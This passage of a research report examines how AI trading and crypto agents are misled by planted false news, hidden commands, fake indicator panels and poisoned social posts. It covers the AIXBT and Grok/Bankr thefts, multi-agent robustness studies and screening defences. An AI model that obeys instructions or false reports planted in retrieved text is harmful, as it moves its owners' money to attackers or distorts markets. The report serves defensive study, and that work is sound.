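An older theft was a break-in that could easily be mistaken for an attack on a model. AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025, it sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), from the OECD's incident monitor, states that malicious prompts triggered the transfer. On that description alone, the case sounds much like the theft from Grok's wallet.

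But the attacker had first gained access to the control panel that AIXBT's operator used to run the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* (2025) describes two fraudulent prompts that the attacker reportedly added to the agent's queue through the panel. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the maintainer's team responded by pausing the panel and moving the keys.

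The agent received these orders through its operator's usual channel, so even a model that rejected every command in retrieved text would have had reason to obey them. The missing safeguard was better control over who could log in.

The cases can now be sorted by what the attacker did to obtain the money:

| Case | Classification | Loss | How well established is the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaOS, reply on X | False instruction | A small payment by the researchers' agent | Very well: a controlled demonstration |
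| ElizaOS, shared memory | False evidence combined with a false instruction | None, because it ran on a test network | Very well: a controlled demonstration |
| Grok and Bankr | False instruction | About $150,000–200,000, of which 80% came back | Well: Bankr's account fits the public record of the transfer |
| 14 Bankr wallets | Unresolved, possibly ordinary intrusion | Disputed | Poorly |
| AIXBT | Ordinary intrusion, followed by false instructions | About $100,000 | Fairly well, but mostly from the maintainer's account |

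### Would anyone notice a loss from false news?

None of these cases is a confirmed loss caused by an agent acting on false market news. Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause such a loss by using many fake accounts to praise a token, then selling it after agents that follow social media have bought it. They did not test this.

Such a loss would be much harder to recognise than a theft. Suppose an agent reads a false report and sells its owner's 300 shares at $50, and the price then rises to $52. The owner is $600 worse off than without the report, but the account statement shows an authorised sale at the market price and the full $15,000 in cash. An owner who had told the agent to trade on news would most likely blame the missed gain on bad luck.

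To show that a false report caused a trading agent to sell shares, an investigator would need a copy of what the agent read, evidence that the report was false, and a way to rerun the decision without the report. The agent's written reasoning might mention the report, but that wouldn't prove that the agent would otherwise have kept the shares.

The text may also disappear. In the Grok case, someone deleted the attacker's original message, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. Investigators could still follow the stolen tokens because the blockchain had recorded the transfer. If an agent traded on a false news post that was later deleted, the post would be the main evidence, because even a public blockchain would record only the trade and not the agent's reason for making it.

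Public lists of incidents are unlikely to fill this gap. The OECD monitor collects its cases from news reports, and the AI Incident Database's entry on Grok is also based on published articles. Reporters cover a famous chatbot that gives away a six-figure sum, but not a customer whose agent sold 300 shares too early, so the absence of such cases from these lists is only weak evidence that they don't occur.

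They may also be rare because attackers can make more by getting an agent to send them money directly. Wang and Saxena estimated that trading ahead of a fooled agent might earn an attacker about $10 per agent, whereas one order to Bankrbot moved tokens worth more than $150,000. But if an agent can trade shares and cannot make payments, an attacker has to profit through its trades.

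## Can one false report move a whole market?

One agent's $16,000 order barely moves the price of a large company's shares, so an attacker who wants to profit from a price change needs many traders to act on the same report. False reports moved real markets within minutes in 2008, 2013 and 2025. The first two happened before language-model agents existed, and none of the accounts below links such agents to the third.

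### 2008: an old article with a new date

In September 2008, a December 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. A Google program that collects news found the link and added the article to its search index. Google (2008) later said the only date its program could find with the article was 7 September 2008.

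The next morning, a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, the reporter thought the article was new because of its date and because the page mentioned a current hurricane. The reporter then sent the news to Bloomberg, whose terminals many traders use.

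*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next. Times are approximate and in New York time.

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The reporter's summary goes to Bloomberg's subscriber service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | A steep fall begins | – |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | – |
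| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the share | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg states that the story dates from 2002 | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

This was a retrieval failure without an attacker. A program attached a new date to an old document, and a person trusted the date. A trading agent that searches by similarity could make the same mistake, because a similarity score doesn't depend on a text's age. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the share was trading at about $12, so an agent that compared the article with its own price data could have caught the error.

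The backtests described earlier left out this kind of price movement. An agent that sold 300 United shares at the lowest price would have received $900 for shares worth $3,555 a few minutes before and $3,276 at the close.

Buyers had pushed United's share price from $3 back to about $8 before Bloomberg reported the denial, but the full recovery was slow. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the share would have cost without the false news, using movements in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. United's price was still unusually low after three trading days and reached the estimated level only on the seventh day. The researchers tested several explanations for the delay and found no evidence for any of them.

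The report also affected companies it had nothing to do with. Shares in four other large US airlines fell 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%.

Nobody has established how much of the selling came from programs. Carvalho and colleagues cite research showing that investors traded more often and more aggressively during the sharp price movements, but not in larger amounts. Programs that split orders into small pieces would produce this pattern, but so would people using ordinary order-routing software.

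### 2013: $136 billion in three minutes

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.93% within about three minutes. The news agency corrected the report at 1:12 p.m. (Associated Press, 2013), and the index ended the day up 1.04% (The Fiscal Times, *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*, 2013).

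Reuters calculated the famous figure of about $136 billion by applying the 0.93% fall to the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion, according to the International Business Times. The latest trade sets the value of every share in a company, including those whose owners did nothing, so the figure does not mean that investors sold $136 billion of shares or lost that much for good.

The United case shows how large this effect can be. Out-Law News (2008) reports that 15 million shares were traded as United's price fell to $3. Even at that morning's highest price, those shares would have cost less than $190 million, but United's market value fell by about $1.2 billion.

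Many people blamed the 2013 fall on computers. *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) describes work in which the media scholar Tero Karppi treats the fall as computer-driven because of its speed. The Daily Maverick reports that some traders also blamed automatic trading, and quotes an SEC commissioner as saying that he could not yet tell what the facts were.

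The speed suggests automated trading, but a person can also read one sentence and sell within three minutes. These accounts do not include records of who placed the orders and how, which would be needed to settle the question.

### 2025: the price seemed to confirm the rumour

On the morning of 7 April 2025, Fox News asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether President Trump would pause his new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. Less than two hours later, a false headline claimed that he had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

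GBH (2025), citing Dow Jones Market Data, reports that the value of US stocks swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain, according to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025).

GBH traces the rumour to a small account on X called Hammer Capital, but that account probably did not start the rally. *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) found that prices began to rise at 10:09, two minutes before the account's post. The account's owner said trading desks were already passing the headline around. Nobody has identified the original source.

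A larger account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim at 10:13. Czopek says the people who run it judged the headline credible partly because the market was already moving. CNBC then aired the claim, and Reuters published it based on CNBC's report. At 10:33, a CNBC reporter said the White House had called the claim "fake news".

A trading agent could make the same error as the people behind that account. If it checks a rumour against the latest prices after other traders have acted on the rumour, the prices will seem to confirm it. The price-history safeguard tested on the Bitcoin agent might therefore work worst when a false report has already spread widely.

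Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within fractions of a second. People took part too, since traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered as prices rose. Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day tariff pause for most countries, so an owner whose agent had bought on the false headline and held might have made money.

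### Would language-model agents all make the same mistake?

People who read the same false report often disagree about what to do. Wang and Saxena argue that this disagreement helps keep markets stable, because sellers need someone who is willing to buy. They expect trading agents to disagree less, since thousands of them may read the same public feeds through a few similar models.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how similarly models trade. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and split each model's order into two parts. One part responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, and the other part was everything that this gap did not explain. If the unexplained parts are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large group. If they are correlated, some of the error remains:

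Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

- r̄ is the average unexplained part across all the agents, and Var(r̄) is its variance, a measure of how widely it varies.
- N is the number of agents.
- σ² is the variance for a single agent.
- ρ is the average correlation between two agents, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always move together.

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and found that it could not fall below 0.010, however many models were added. Even an unlimited number would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders would.

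The correlation was higher between more capable models, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. The 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, so many pairs share a model and the statistical tests probably overstate the trend's certainty.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock, in which language-model agents traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. When the agents received accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as language-model agents made up more of the market. When every agent repeatedly read eight comments claiming that the stock was worth 25–30% less than its stated value, the price followed the true value less closely as the proportion of language-model agents grew. With only language-model agents trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven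 times the baseline.

This is good evidence that shared false information can turn a helpful group of traders into a harmful one, but the test was severe. The comments never stopped, and nobody corrected them. They also combined false evidence with an instruction to trade on the lower value. All the language-model agents in each market ran the same model.

The simulation also can't show how many agents it would take to cause trouble in a real market. It updated the price using the total of all orders divided by the number of traders, so only the agents' share of the market mattered.

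Agents that use the same model won't necessarily make the same trade either. Lopez-Lira created value investors, trend followers and contrarians just by changing the instructions, and found that bubbles depended on the mix of agents. Wang and Saxena's agent also reacted differently depending on its plan, trading mode and holdings.

### How large would the forced orders be?

If N agents each place a $16,000 order, the orders total N × $16,000. The table compares this total with the daily trading in shares of two invented companies, a very large one with $10 billion a day and a small one with $5 million a day.

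| Agents | Total orders | Share of the large company's daily trading | Compared with the small company's daily trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.6 million | 0.016% | 32% |
| 1,000 | $16 million | 0.16% | 3.2 days' worth |
| 10,000 | $160 million | 1.6% | 32 days' worth |
| 150,000 | $2.4 billion | 24% | 480 days' worth |

The last row uses Robinhood's count of accounts opened for customers' own agents. It is an extreme case because it assumes that every account has the same buying power and that every agent follows the same share and accepts the same report as true.

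The timing of the orders matters as much as their total value. US exchanges are open for 390 minutes in a regular day, so about $26 million of the large company's shares change hands in an average minute. Orders from 10,000 agents would equal about six minutes of normal trading. They could move the price sharply if they all arrived within a few seconds, but might go unnoticed if spread over a whole day. For the small company, a single agent's order is larger than an average minute's trading.

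Small companies are therefore much easier targets. But fewer agents are likely to be following any one of them, and false bad news can only trigger sell orders from agents that own the share or can sell it short.

### What is measured, and what is inferred?

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena measured forced orders in one account at a time, so their claim that many accounts could set off a crash is an inference. They also don't use the 2013 crash to estimate how many agents that would take, because they know of no estimate of how many programs read the tweet.

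In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then placed hundreds of agents that decide in the same way in a simulated market. One false headline crashed that market in every run with 400 agents.

They also simulated a fall the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from the value of US shares. With no false news, 400 agents that sell when prices drop deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%.

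These results show that a cascade is possible under the simulation's rules. But the figure of 400 agents is weak evidence about real exchanges, because it depends on the size of the simulated market. If each agent held 300 shares, as in Wang and Saxena's tests of single decisions, 400 agents would sell 120,000 shares, less than 1% of the number traded as United's share price fell.

Each simulated agent also sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Real agents check the news at different times, and some use limit orders instead of selling at any price.

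Financial authorities also consider correlated trading possible. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* (2025) reports the Bank's warning that AI could cause correlated behaviour. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned that shared models and data could lead institutions to act alike and amplify herding, according to The Asian Banker.

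The FSB's warning is about financial institutions, though. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* lists the uses of AI agents as fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also named frontier AI as a risk in an August 2026 letter to the G20, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, cautions that the letter is about cyber risk and does not describe autonomous agents as a threat to the whole system. None of these warnings is evidence that trading agents have already caused a crash.

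### What could stop a cascade?

A false report sets off a cascade when the first trades cause more trades. Suppose agents that act on the report sell a stock and push its price from $50 to $47. Any agents with stop-loss orders at $47 then sell too, even if they never read the report. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, lists such simultaneous exits among the "mechanistically plausible risks".

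Traders looking for bargains can push the price back up. If they know the share is still worth $50, they can buy at $47 and profit when the price recovers. This is a form of arbitrage, and United's rebound to $8 before the denial suggests it can work within minutes. But the buyers need money and enough confidence that the report is false, and United's slow return to its expected price shows that they may not fully correct the price quickly.

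Some exchanges also require firms called market makers to keep quoting prices at which they will buy and sell. Wang and Saxena argue that a market maker could not absorb a large burst of orders on one side of the market. A market maker can also lower the price it offers, so the requirement ensures that sellers find a buyer but not that they get a good price.

Trading halts give people time to check a report. US exchanges let each stock trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close.

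The bands, which exchanges introduced after the 2010 Flash Crash, would probably have interrupted United's fall much earlier than Nasdaq did in 2008. The market-wide rule would not have helped in the other two cases, because the 2013 fall was far too small to trigger it and the rule does not apply to rises like the one in 2025.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, none of the 300 runs with a false headline triggered the trading pause for single shares. A burst of selling that ends within 15 seconds could avoid the pause, though bands would still limit the prices of real trades.

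These halts also apply only during regular trading hours. Wang and Saxena think a crash on the scale of 2013 would require a report that reaches many agents at once, a market with few other traders, and no time for a person to step in. These conditions are most likely to occur together when agents trade before the market opens or after it closes.

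## Do stronger models or teams of agents prevent it?

Most of the trading decisions examined so far came from single calls to GPT-4o-mini. An owner could reasonably hope that a stronger model would detect a false report, or that several agents would catch each other's mistakes.

### What a stronger model can check

Wang and Saxena retested five of their strongest false reports on two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the second of which reasons before it answers. Two of the reports, the chief executive's arrest and the finance chief's admission, were the false facts that had changed every decision in the main test. They ran each report three times on each of five stocks.

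| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague sentiment (one text) | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicator panel (one text) | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Fake agreement (one text) | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **Mean of the five texts** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

Wang and Saxena explain GPT-4o's results by what the model can check. The agent's input already contains real indicators, so if a planted panel puts the relative strength index at 18 and the real reading is 55, a careful model can notice the contradiction without outside help. But nothing in the input shows whether police arrested the chief executive, so even a strong model would need another source to check that.

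This argument is sound, but the data only partly support it. GPT-5 should be at least as good as GPT-4o at spotting a contradiction, yet the fake panel changed 60% of its decisions. GPT-4o's improvement on the panel is also tiny, since 20% of 15 runs is only three. The drop for fake agreement, from eight runs to none, is better evidence.

GPT-5's lower rate on false facts may overstate its resistance to them. The two reports never changed its decisions on Apple and Microsoft, where it planned to hold and owned nothing. With nothing to sell, it may have held without doubting the arrest. On the other three stocks, the reports changed about 72% of its decisions, a figure calculated from the overall rate.

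The near tie between GPT-4o and GPT-5 also depends on which texts the test used. Two of them were false facts, so that kind of text counts twice in the mean. If each kind counted once, the rates would be 57% for GPT-4o-mini, 32% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5.

### A warning label made one model look immune

All of these runs kept the marker that flagged the false report as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also ran the earlier comparison of marked reports and ordinary headlines on three more models. Each figure in the table comes from 108 runs.

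| Model | Marked as adversarial | Ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the false item when the marker was present, as an owner would want. But a real attacker won't label a false report, so the 0% result shows only that the model heeds a warning. A buyer who compared these models on the marked test alone would have wrongly concluded that Claude was immune.

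The change in the item's position may again have contributed. The effect ranged from none for GPT-4.1-mini to 46 points for Claude, so it is hard to guess how GPT-4o and GPT-5 would respond to ordinary headlines. Wang and Saxena tested those two models only with the marker in the five-text comparison.

None of these tests covers GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, the models that Robinhood now offers. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which three other recent models sold in most runs after a false report of an SEC investigation. It is therefore too early to assume that the newest models are safe, or that they are as vulnerable as GPT-4o-mini.

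### Models that stayed steady because they barely traded

An attacker can also manipulate prices. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on six cryptocurrency trading tasks under four conditions. One condition used real historical prices, and the other three added random noise and bursts of volume, false breakouts from a price range, or false signals designed to fool common trading strategies. The score, out of 100, combined the return, the share of winning trades, the largest drawdown and the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary.

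Seven of the 12 models scored about 33 under every condition. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models followed a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying and holding, which would make them look robust because they hardly react to anything.

The results for GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 are more encouraging. They scored between 45.8 and 49.2 under all four conditions, which suggests that they traded actively and that the false signals did little harm. Gemma3-27B, a much smaller model, scored 62.7 on clean prices but only 34.2 with random noise.

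Gemma scored 55.2 with the signals designed to fool traders, higher than any other model, although Yuan and colleagues call it the most exploitable. If its weakness were sensitivity to manipulation, those signals should have lowered its score more than random noise did. With six tasks and one run per model, luck could easily explain this pattern.

The study also reports that extended reasoning had almost no effect on trading. It raised Qwen3-32B's score for retrieving financial information by 26 points and its cryptocurrency score by only 0.3. But Qwen3-32B was one of the seven models that seemed to follow a fixed strategy, so this is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help a model that trades actively. TraderBench did not include false news, so even a model that handled the benchmark's false prices well could still accept a false report of an arrest.

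### Three ways to arrange a team

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions. Wang and Saxena placed the same trader at the end of three arrangements:

- **Chain:** news analyst → risk evaluator → trader.
- **Aggregator:** three analysts (company fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment) → aggregator → trader.
- **Debate:** three analysts assess the stock separately and exchange views for two rounds → trader, which reads the whole discussion.

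| Planted text | One agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Fake agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Mean** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

These rates count decisions that differ from what the single agent would have done without the attack. A team that trades less often could look safer on this measure without resisting the attack, so Wang and Saxena also compared each team's decisions with those it made when it wasn't attacked. On that measure, the rates were 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate.

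The test was small, with eight stocks, one text for each kind of attack and five runs of each combination. The 12% figure for a false fact is what an attack would get if it always worked on one stock and never on the other seven. The gap between the aggregator and the debate is far too large to be explained by a few runs, but the smaller differences between kinds of attack could change with other texts.

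### How a debate turns one report into three opinions

Suppose the news contains a false report of an arrest. All three analysts read it and mention it in the first round. In the second round, each sees that the other two also mentioned an arrest, which seems to confirm the report. The trader then reads a discussion in which three analysts agree, although they all got the claim from the same post.

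A simple vote wouldn't solve this, even if the analysts made their mistakes independently. If a report has a 75% chance of fooling each analyst, the chance that it fools at least two of the three is

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 84%

A majority vote among independent voters is more reliable than a single voter only if each voter is right more than half the time. If a false report misleads most analysts, adding more analysts makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

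An attacker doesn't need to know that the target uses a debate, because the original text already works against one almost every time. In a separate test on six stocks, Wang and Saxena added an invented claim that analysts had unanimously agreed to sell. This raised the success rate from 83% to 100% against a single agent but only from 97% to 100% against the debate.

### Why the aggregator's trader held back

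The aggregator did not remove the false claim. In every run of all three teams, the claim still appeared in the output of at least one agent upstream of the trader. According to Wang and Saxena, the aggregator weighs the claim against the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, then passes on a cautious summary. The trader sees a possible problem instead of a dramatic headline, and doesn't act on it.

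The chain has only one analyst, yet it reduced the false fact's success rate to the same 12%, which suggests that comparing several analysts isn't the only thing that helps. It may be enough for another agent to rewrite the report in calmer words or review the risk before the trader sees it. The aggregator did much better against fake panels and fake agreement, where comparing different kinds of evidence should matter more.

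More importantly, the experiment doesn't show whether the aggregator's trader would also hold back after a real arrest. Wang and Saxena put this team's false-positive rate at about zero because it made the same eight decisions as the single agent on ordinary news. But only one of those decisions was a trade, and none followed real breaking news. An aggregator that discounted every surprising report, true or false, would have the same false-positive rate.

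### A month of hostile posts about Apple

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents against a sustained campaign of strongly negative posts about Apple. The attacker's posts made up between 15% and 75% of the posts that the social-media analyst read. Two other analysts read genuine news and company fundamentals. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the simulation covered November 2021.

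The researchers subtracted each day's forecast without the attack from the forecast with it, then averaged the differences. A negative number means that the attack made the forecasts more pessimistic on average. They did not count how many decisions changed. The table gives the range across all five levels of poisoning.

| Arrangement | Shift in the final forecast | Change in the month's return |
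|---|---|---|
| One agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 points |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 points |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 points |
| One coordinator for good news, one for bad | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 points |
| Three coordinators with overlapping sources | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 points |

The team with three coordinators shows most clearly that the protection comes from sources the attacker hasn't poisoned. Each coordinator concentrated on two of the three sources, and another agent combined their views, giving less weight to outliers. The coordinator for news and fundamentals barely changed its forecast, because the attacker's posts never reached those sources. If the attacker had planted false news as well, that coordinator would have been exposed too.

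Sua and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the single agent again did worst. But two coordinators no longer did better than one on the forecast, so the ranking among the teams depends on the model.

The returns are weaker evidence than the forecasts, because they also depend on Apple's price and the study covers only one month. The Sharpe ratio improved in several attacked runs. The ratio rose by 7.8 in a test of TradingAgents, an existing open system with a similar team of agents, while the return fell by 2.1 points. Sua and colleagues attribute this to lower volatility and warn against reading it as a benefit of the attack.

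GPT-4o-mini may also have learned about Apple's 2021 performance during training. This could have made the agents more or less resistant to hostile posts than they would be in live trading.

### Why "no architecture is inherently robust"

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, reduced that risk by using only market data from after their models were trained. They tested trading in Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin on 61 trading days in early 2026. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced the trade the attacker wanted, and left out days when the team of agents would have made that trade anyway.

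They began with a team of analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, all using GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, and attacked one role at a time. The table gives the results for attacks meant to cause a sale or a purchase.

| Attack | Access needed | Sale | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news, one article in ten | Public sources | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Commands hidden in social posts | Public sources | 29.8% | 24.0% |
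| A researcher told to argue for the trade | That agent's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader told to do the opposite | That agent's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| A fake order to suspend risk controls | The risk manager's input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager was the most damaging target because it made the final decision, so no other agent could correct it. But an attacker who can only publish posts has no access to its input, so the relevant results for that attacker are the roughly 20% to 30% in the first two rows.

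An ICLR 2026 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, describes the same four roles and five attacks, tested on six technology stocks. It is probably an earlier version of this study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Na and colleagues then compared four ways for three analysts to make a decision. This table covers only the false-news attack, which reached one of the three analysts.

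| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, sale | GPT-4.1, purchase | Qwen3, sale | Qwen3, purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent decides from all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

With GPT-4.1, majority voting was the best protection against a forced sale and the worst against a forced purchase, because a single fooled analyst needs a second vote to form a majority. On 44.6% of the days that counted, at least one of the other analysts already wanted to buy, so a false report to the news analyst could complete the majority. The attack's success rate was almost exactly the same. It rose to 68.7% when the attacker poisoned two analysts' sources instead of one.

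The Qwen3 results for purchases are less precise because the model already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 cases in which an attack could change the decision. Na and colleagues reran part of the GPT-4.1 tests three times, and the rates differed by only 4.2 points on average, so GPT-4.1's large gaps are unlikely to come from randomness in its answers.

### Where the studies really disagree

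Na and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents is inherently robust, while Wang and Saxena found that about 9% of attacks got past an aggregator. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study tested. The 9% figure covers one set of texts on one day, and the attacker never changed an agent's instructions. The nearest equivalent in Na and colleagues' GPT-4.1 tests is a single agent that decides from three reports. Its rates for false news alone were 5.6% and 23.6%, which are not far from 9%, especially since Wang and Saxena's aggregator had a separate trader after it.

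Discussion among analysts also gave mixed results. Debate gave almost no protection in Wang and Saxena's test, where the false report was in the news that the whole team used. Letting GPT-4.1 analysts revise their reports gave fairly good protection in Na and colleagues' test, where the false report reached only one analyst and the other two could contribute evidence that the attacker hadn't touched. The model matters as well, since the Qwen3 team that revised its reports was the most vulnerable of the four Qwen3 teams to false bad news.

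The studies seem to disagree about whether false reports or commands change more decisions. Commands changed far fewer decisions than false reports in Wang and Saxena's main test, but slightly more in Na and colleagues' test, where the difference could be due to chance. The studies also used different commands. Na and colleagues told the analyst to stress risks and reach a cautious conclusion, which fits its job much better than Wang and Saxena's order to abandon its task. Na and colleagues' published examples of false news are about earnings, one of the less effective subjects in Wang and Saxena's tests.

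All three studies found that at least some teams resisted attacks better than a single agent. In Na and colleagues' tests of forced purchases with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against teams. With Qwen3, the rate fell from 87.9% against a single agent to 60.1% against the best team, but only to 82.2% against the worst. These averages include attacks that rewrote an analyst's instructions, so they don't apply directly to an attacker who can only publish false news.

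The safest team by this measure does not always protect the most money. Without an attack, the GPT-4.1 team that voted beat holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points, but false good news reduced that lead to 0.3 points. The same attack reduced the lead of the team with a single deciding agent from 5.4 points to 1.4. These figures exclude trading costs and are averages across only five assets over one quarter, so they are weak evidence of which team would earn more in another period.

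## Can false information be screened out before the agent reads it?

The teams that resisted false news best often included analysts whose sources the attacker hadn't reached. A screen instead removes false items before any model reads them. This is easy when the text contains a sign of tampering, such as a letter from the wrong alphabet, but a well-written false report has none.

### Removing text that people can't see

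The look-alike letters and hidden clauses that Rizvani and colleagues added to headlines are the easiest attacks to screen out. Computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is 1072, so a program searching for "Tesla" won't find the name if it's spelled with the Cyrillic letter.

Text normalisation replaces variants of a character with one standard version. NFKC, a widely used method, turns decorative versions of "a" into an ordinary one, but it leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because that letter belongs to another alphabet. Detecting a Cyrillic "а" used in place of a Latin one requires a separate list of easily confused characters, which the Unicode Consortium publishes. The program should also delete zero-width characters, which can invisibly split a company's name.

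Converting every Cyrillic letter to Latin would damage genuine Russian text. It is safer to convert letters only when matching company names, and to flag any word that mixes alphabets, since such words rarely appear in legitimate English headlines.

To remove hidden text, the program should load the page as a browser would and keep only the text that a reader could see. Deleting the parts that the page's code labels as hidden isn't enough, because an attacker can use white letters on a white background or place text off the screen.

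These steps require few resources and should block very few genuine headlines, so trading systems have little reason to omit them. However, an attacker can respond by writing the false clause in ordinary, visible letters.

### Detecting commands and machine-written text

Planted commands are harder to remove, but many have a recognisable form. Wang and Saxena list several existing defences, all of which target text written as an instruction. Some filters look for phrases that tell the model to ignore its task, and others check whether the model's internal activity changes as if it had started a different task.

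Attackers can avoid the obvious phrases. The post that emptied Grok's wallet disguised its message, and Na and colleagues' commands only told an analyst to stress risks and reach a cautious conclusion. Genuine financial writing also contains many instructions, such as a broker's note telling readers to sell a stock, and a trading agent may need them as evidence.

A filter can also look for text written by a language model. Lu and Zhang tested this in *The Corroboration Illusion* using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text's words are to a language model and is often low for machine-written text. With default settings, their planted articles were easy to separate from genuine ones. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, the scores of the two groups overlapped. Even a perfect detector would miss false reports written by people and flag true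 ones that news outlets wrote with a language model.

### Why wording can't show whether a report is true

On 9 January 2024, someone took control of the SEC's X account and falsely announced that the regulator had approved exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC said the post was false. The SEC approved the funds the next day. A filter that read only the text of the announcement could not have blocked it on 9 January and accepted it on 10 January, when the same text would have been true.

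Wang and Saxena make this argument in general terms. They write a filter as a function D(x) that equals 1 if the filter blocks the text x and 0 if it lets x through. If a false report and a true report have the same text, D(x) must be the same for both.

In practice, some false reports contain clues, so a filter can do better than chance. Suppose 10% of false reports contain an obvious mistake and the other 90% read exactly like genuine breaking news. The filter can block the 10% without blocking any genuine reports. To catch half of the rest, it must also block half of the genuine reports. In total, it blocks 55% of the false reports and 50% of the genuine ones.

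A filter could also learn that some kinds of claims are usually false. If most posts about arrested chief executives are hoaxes, blocking all of them would usually be right, but the agent would then miss the report of a real arrest, which its owner would most want it to read.

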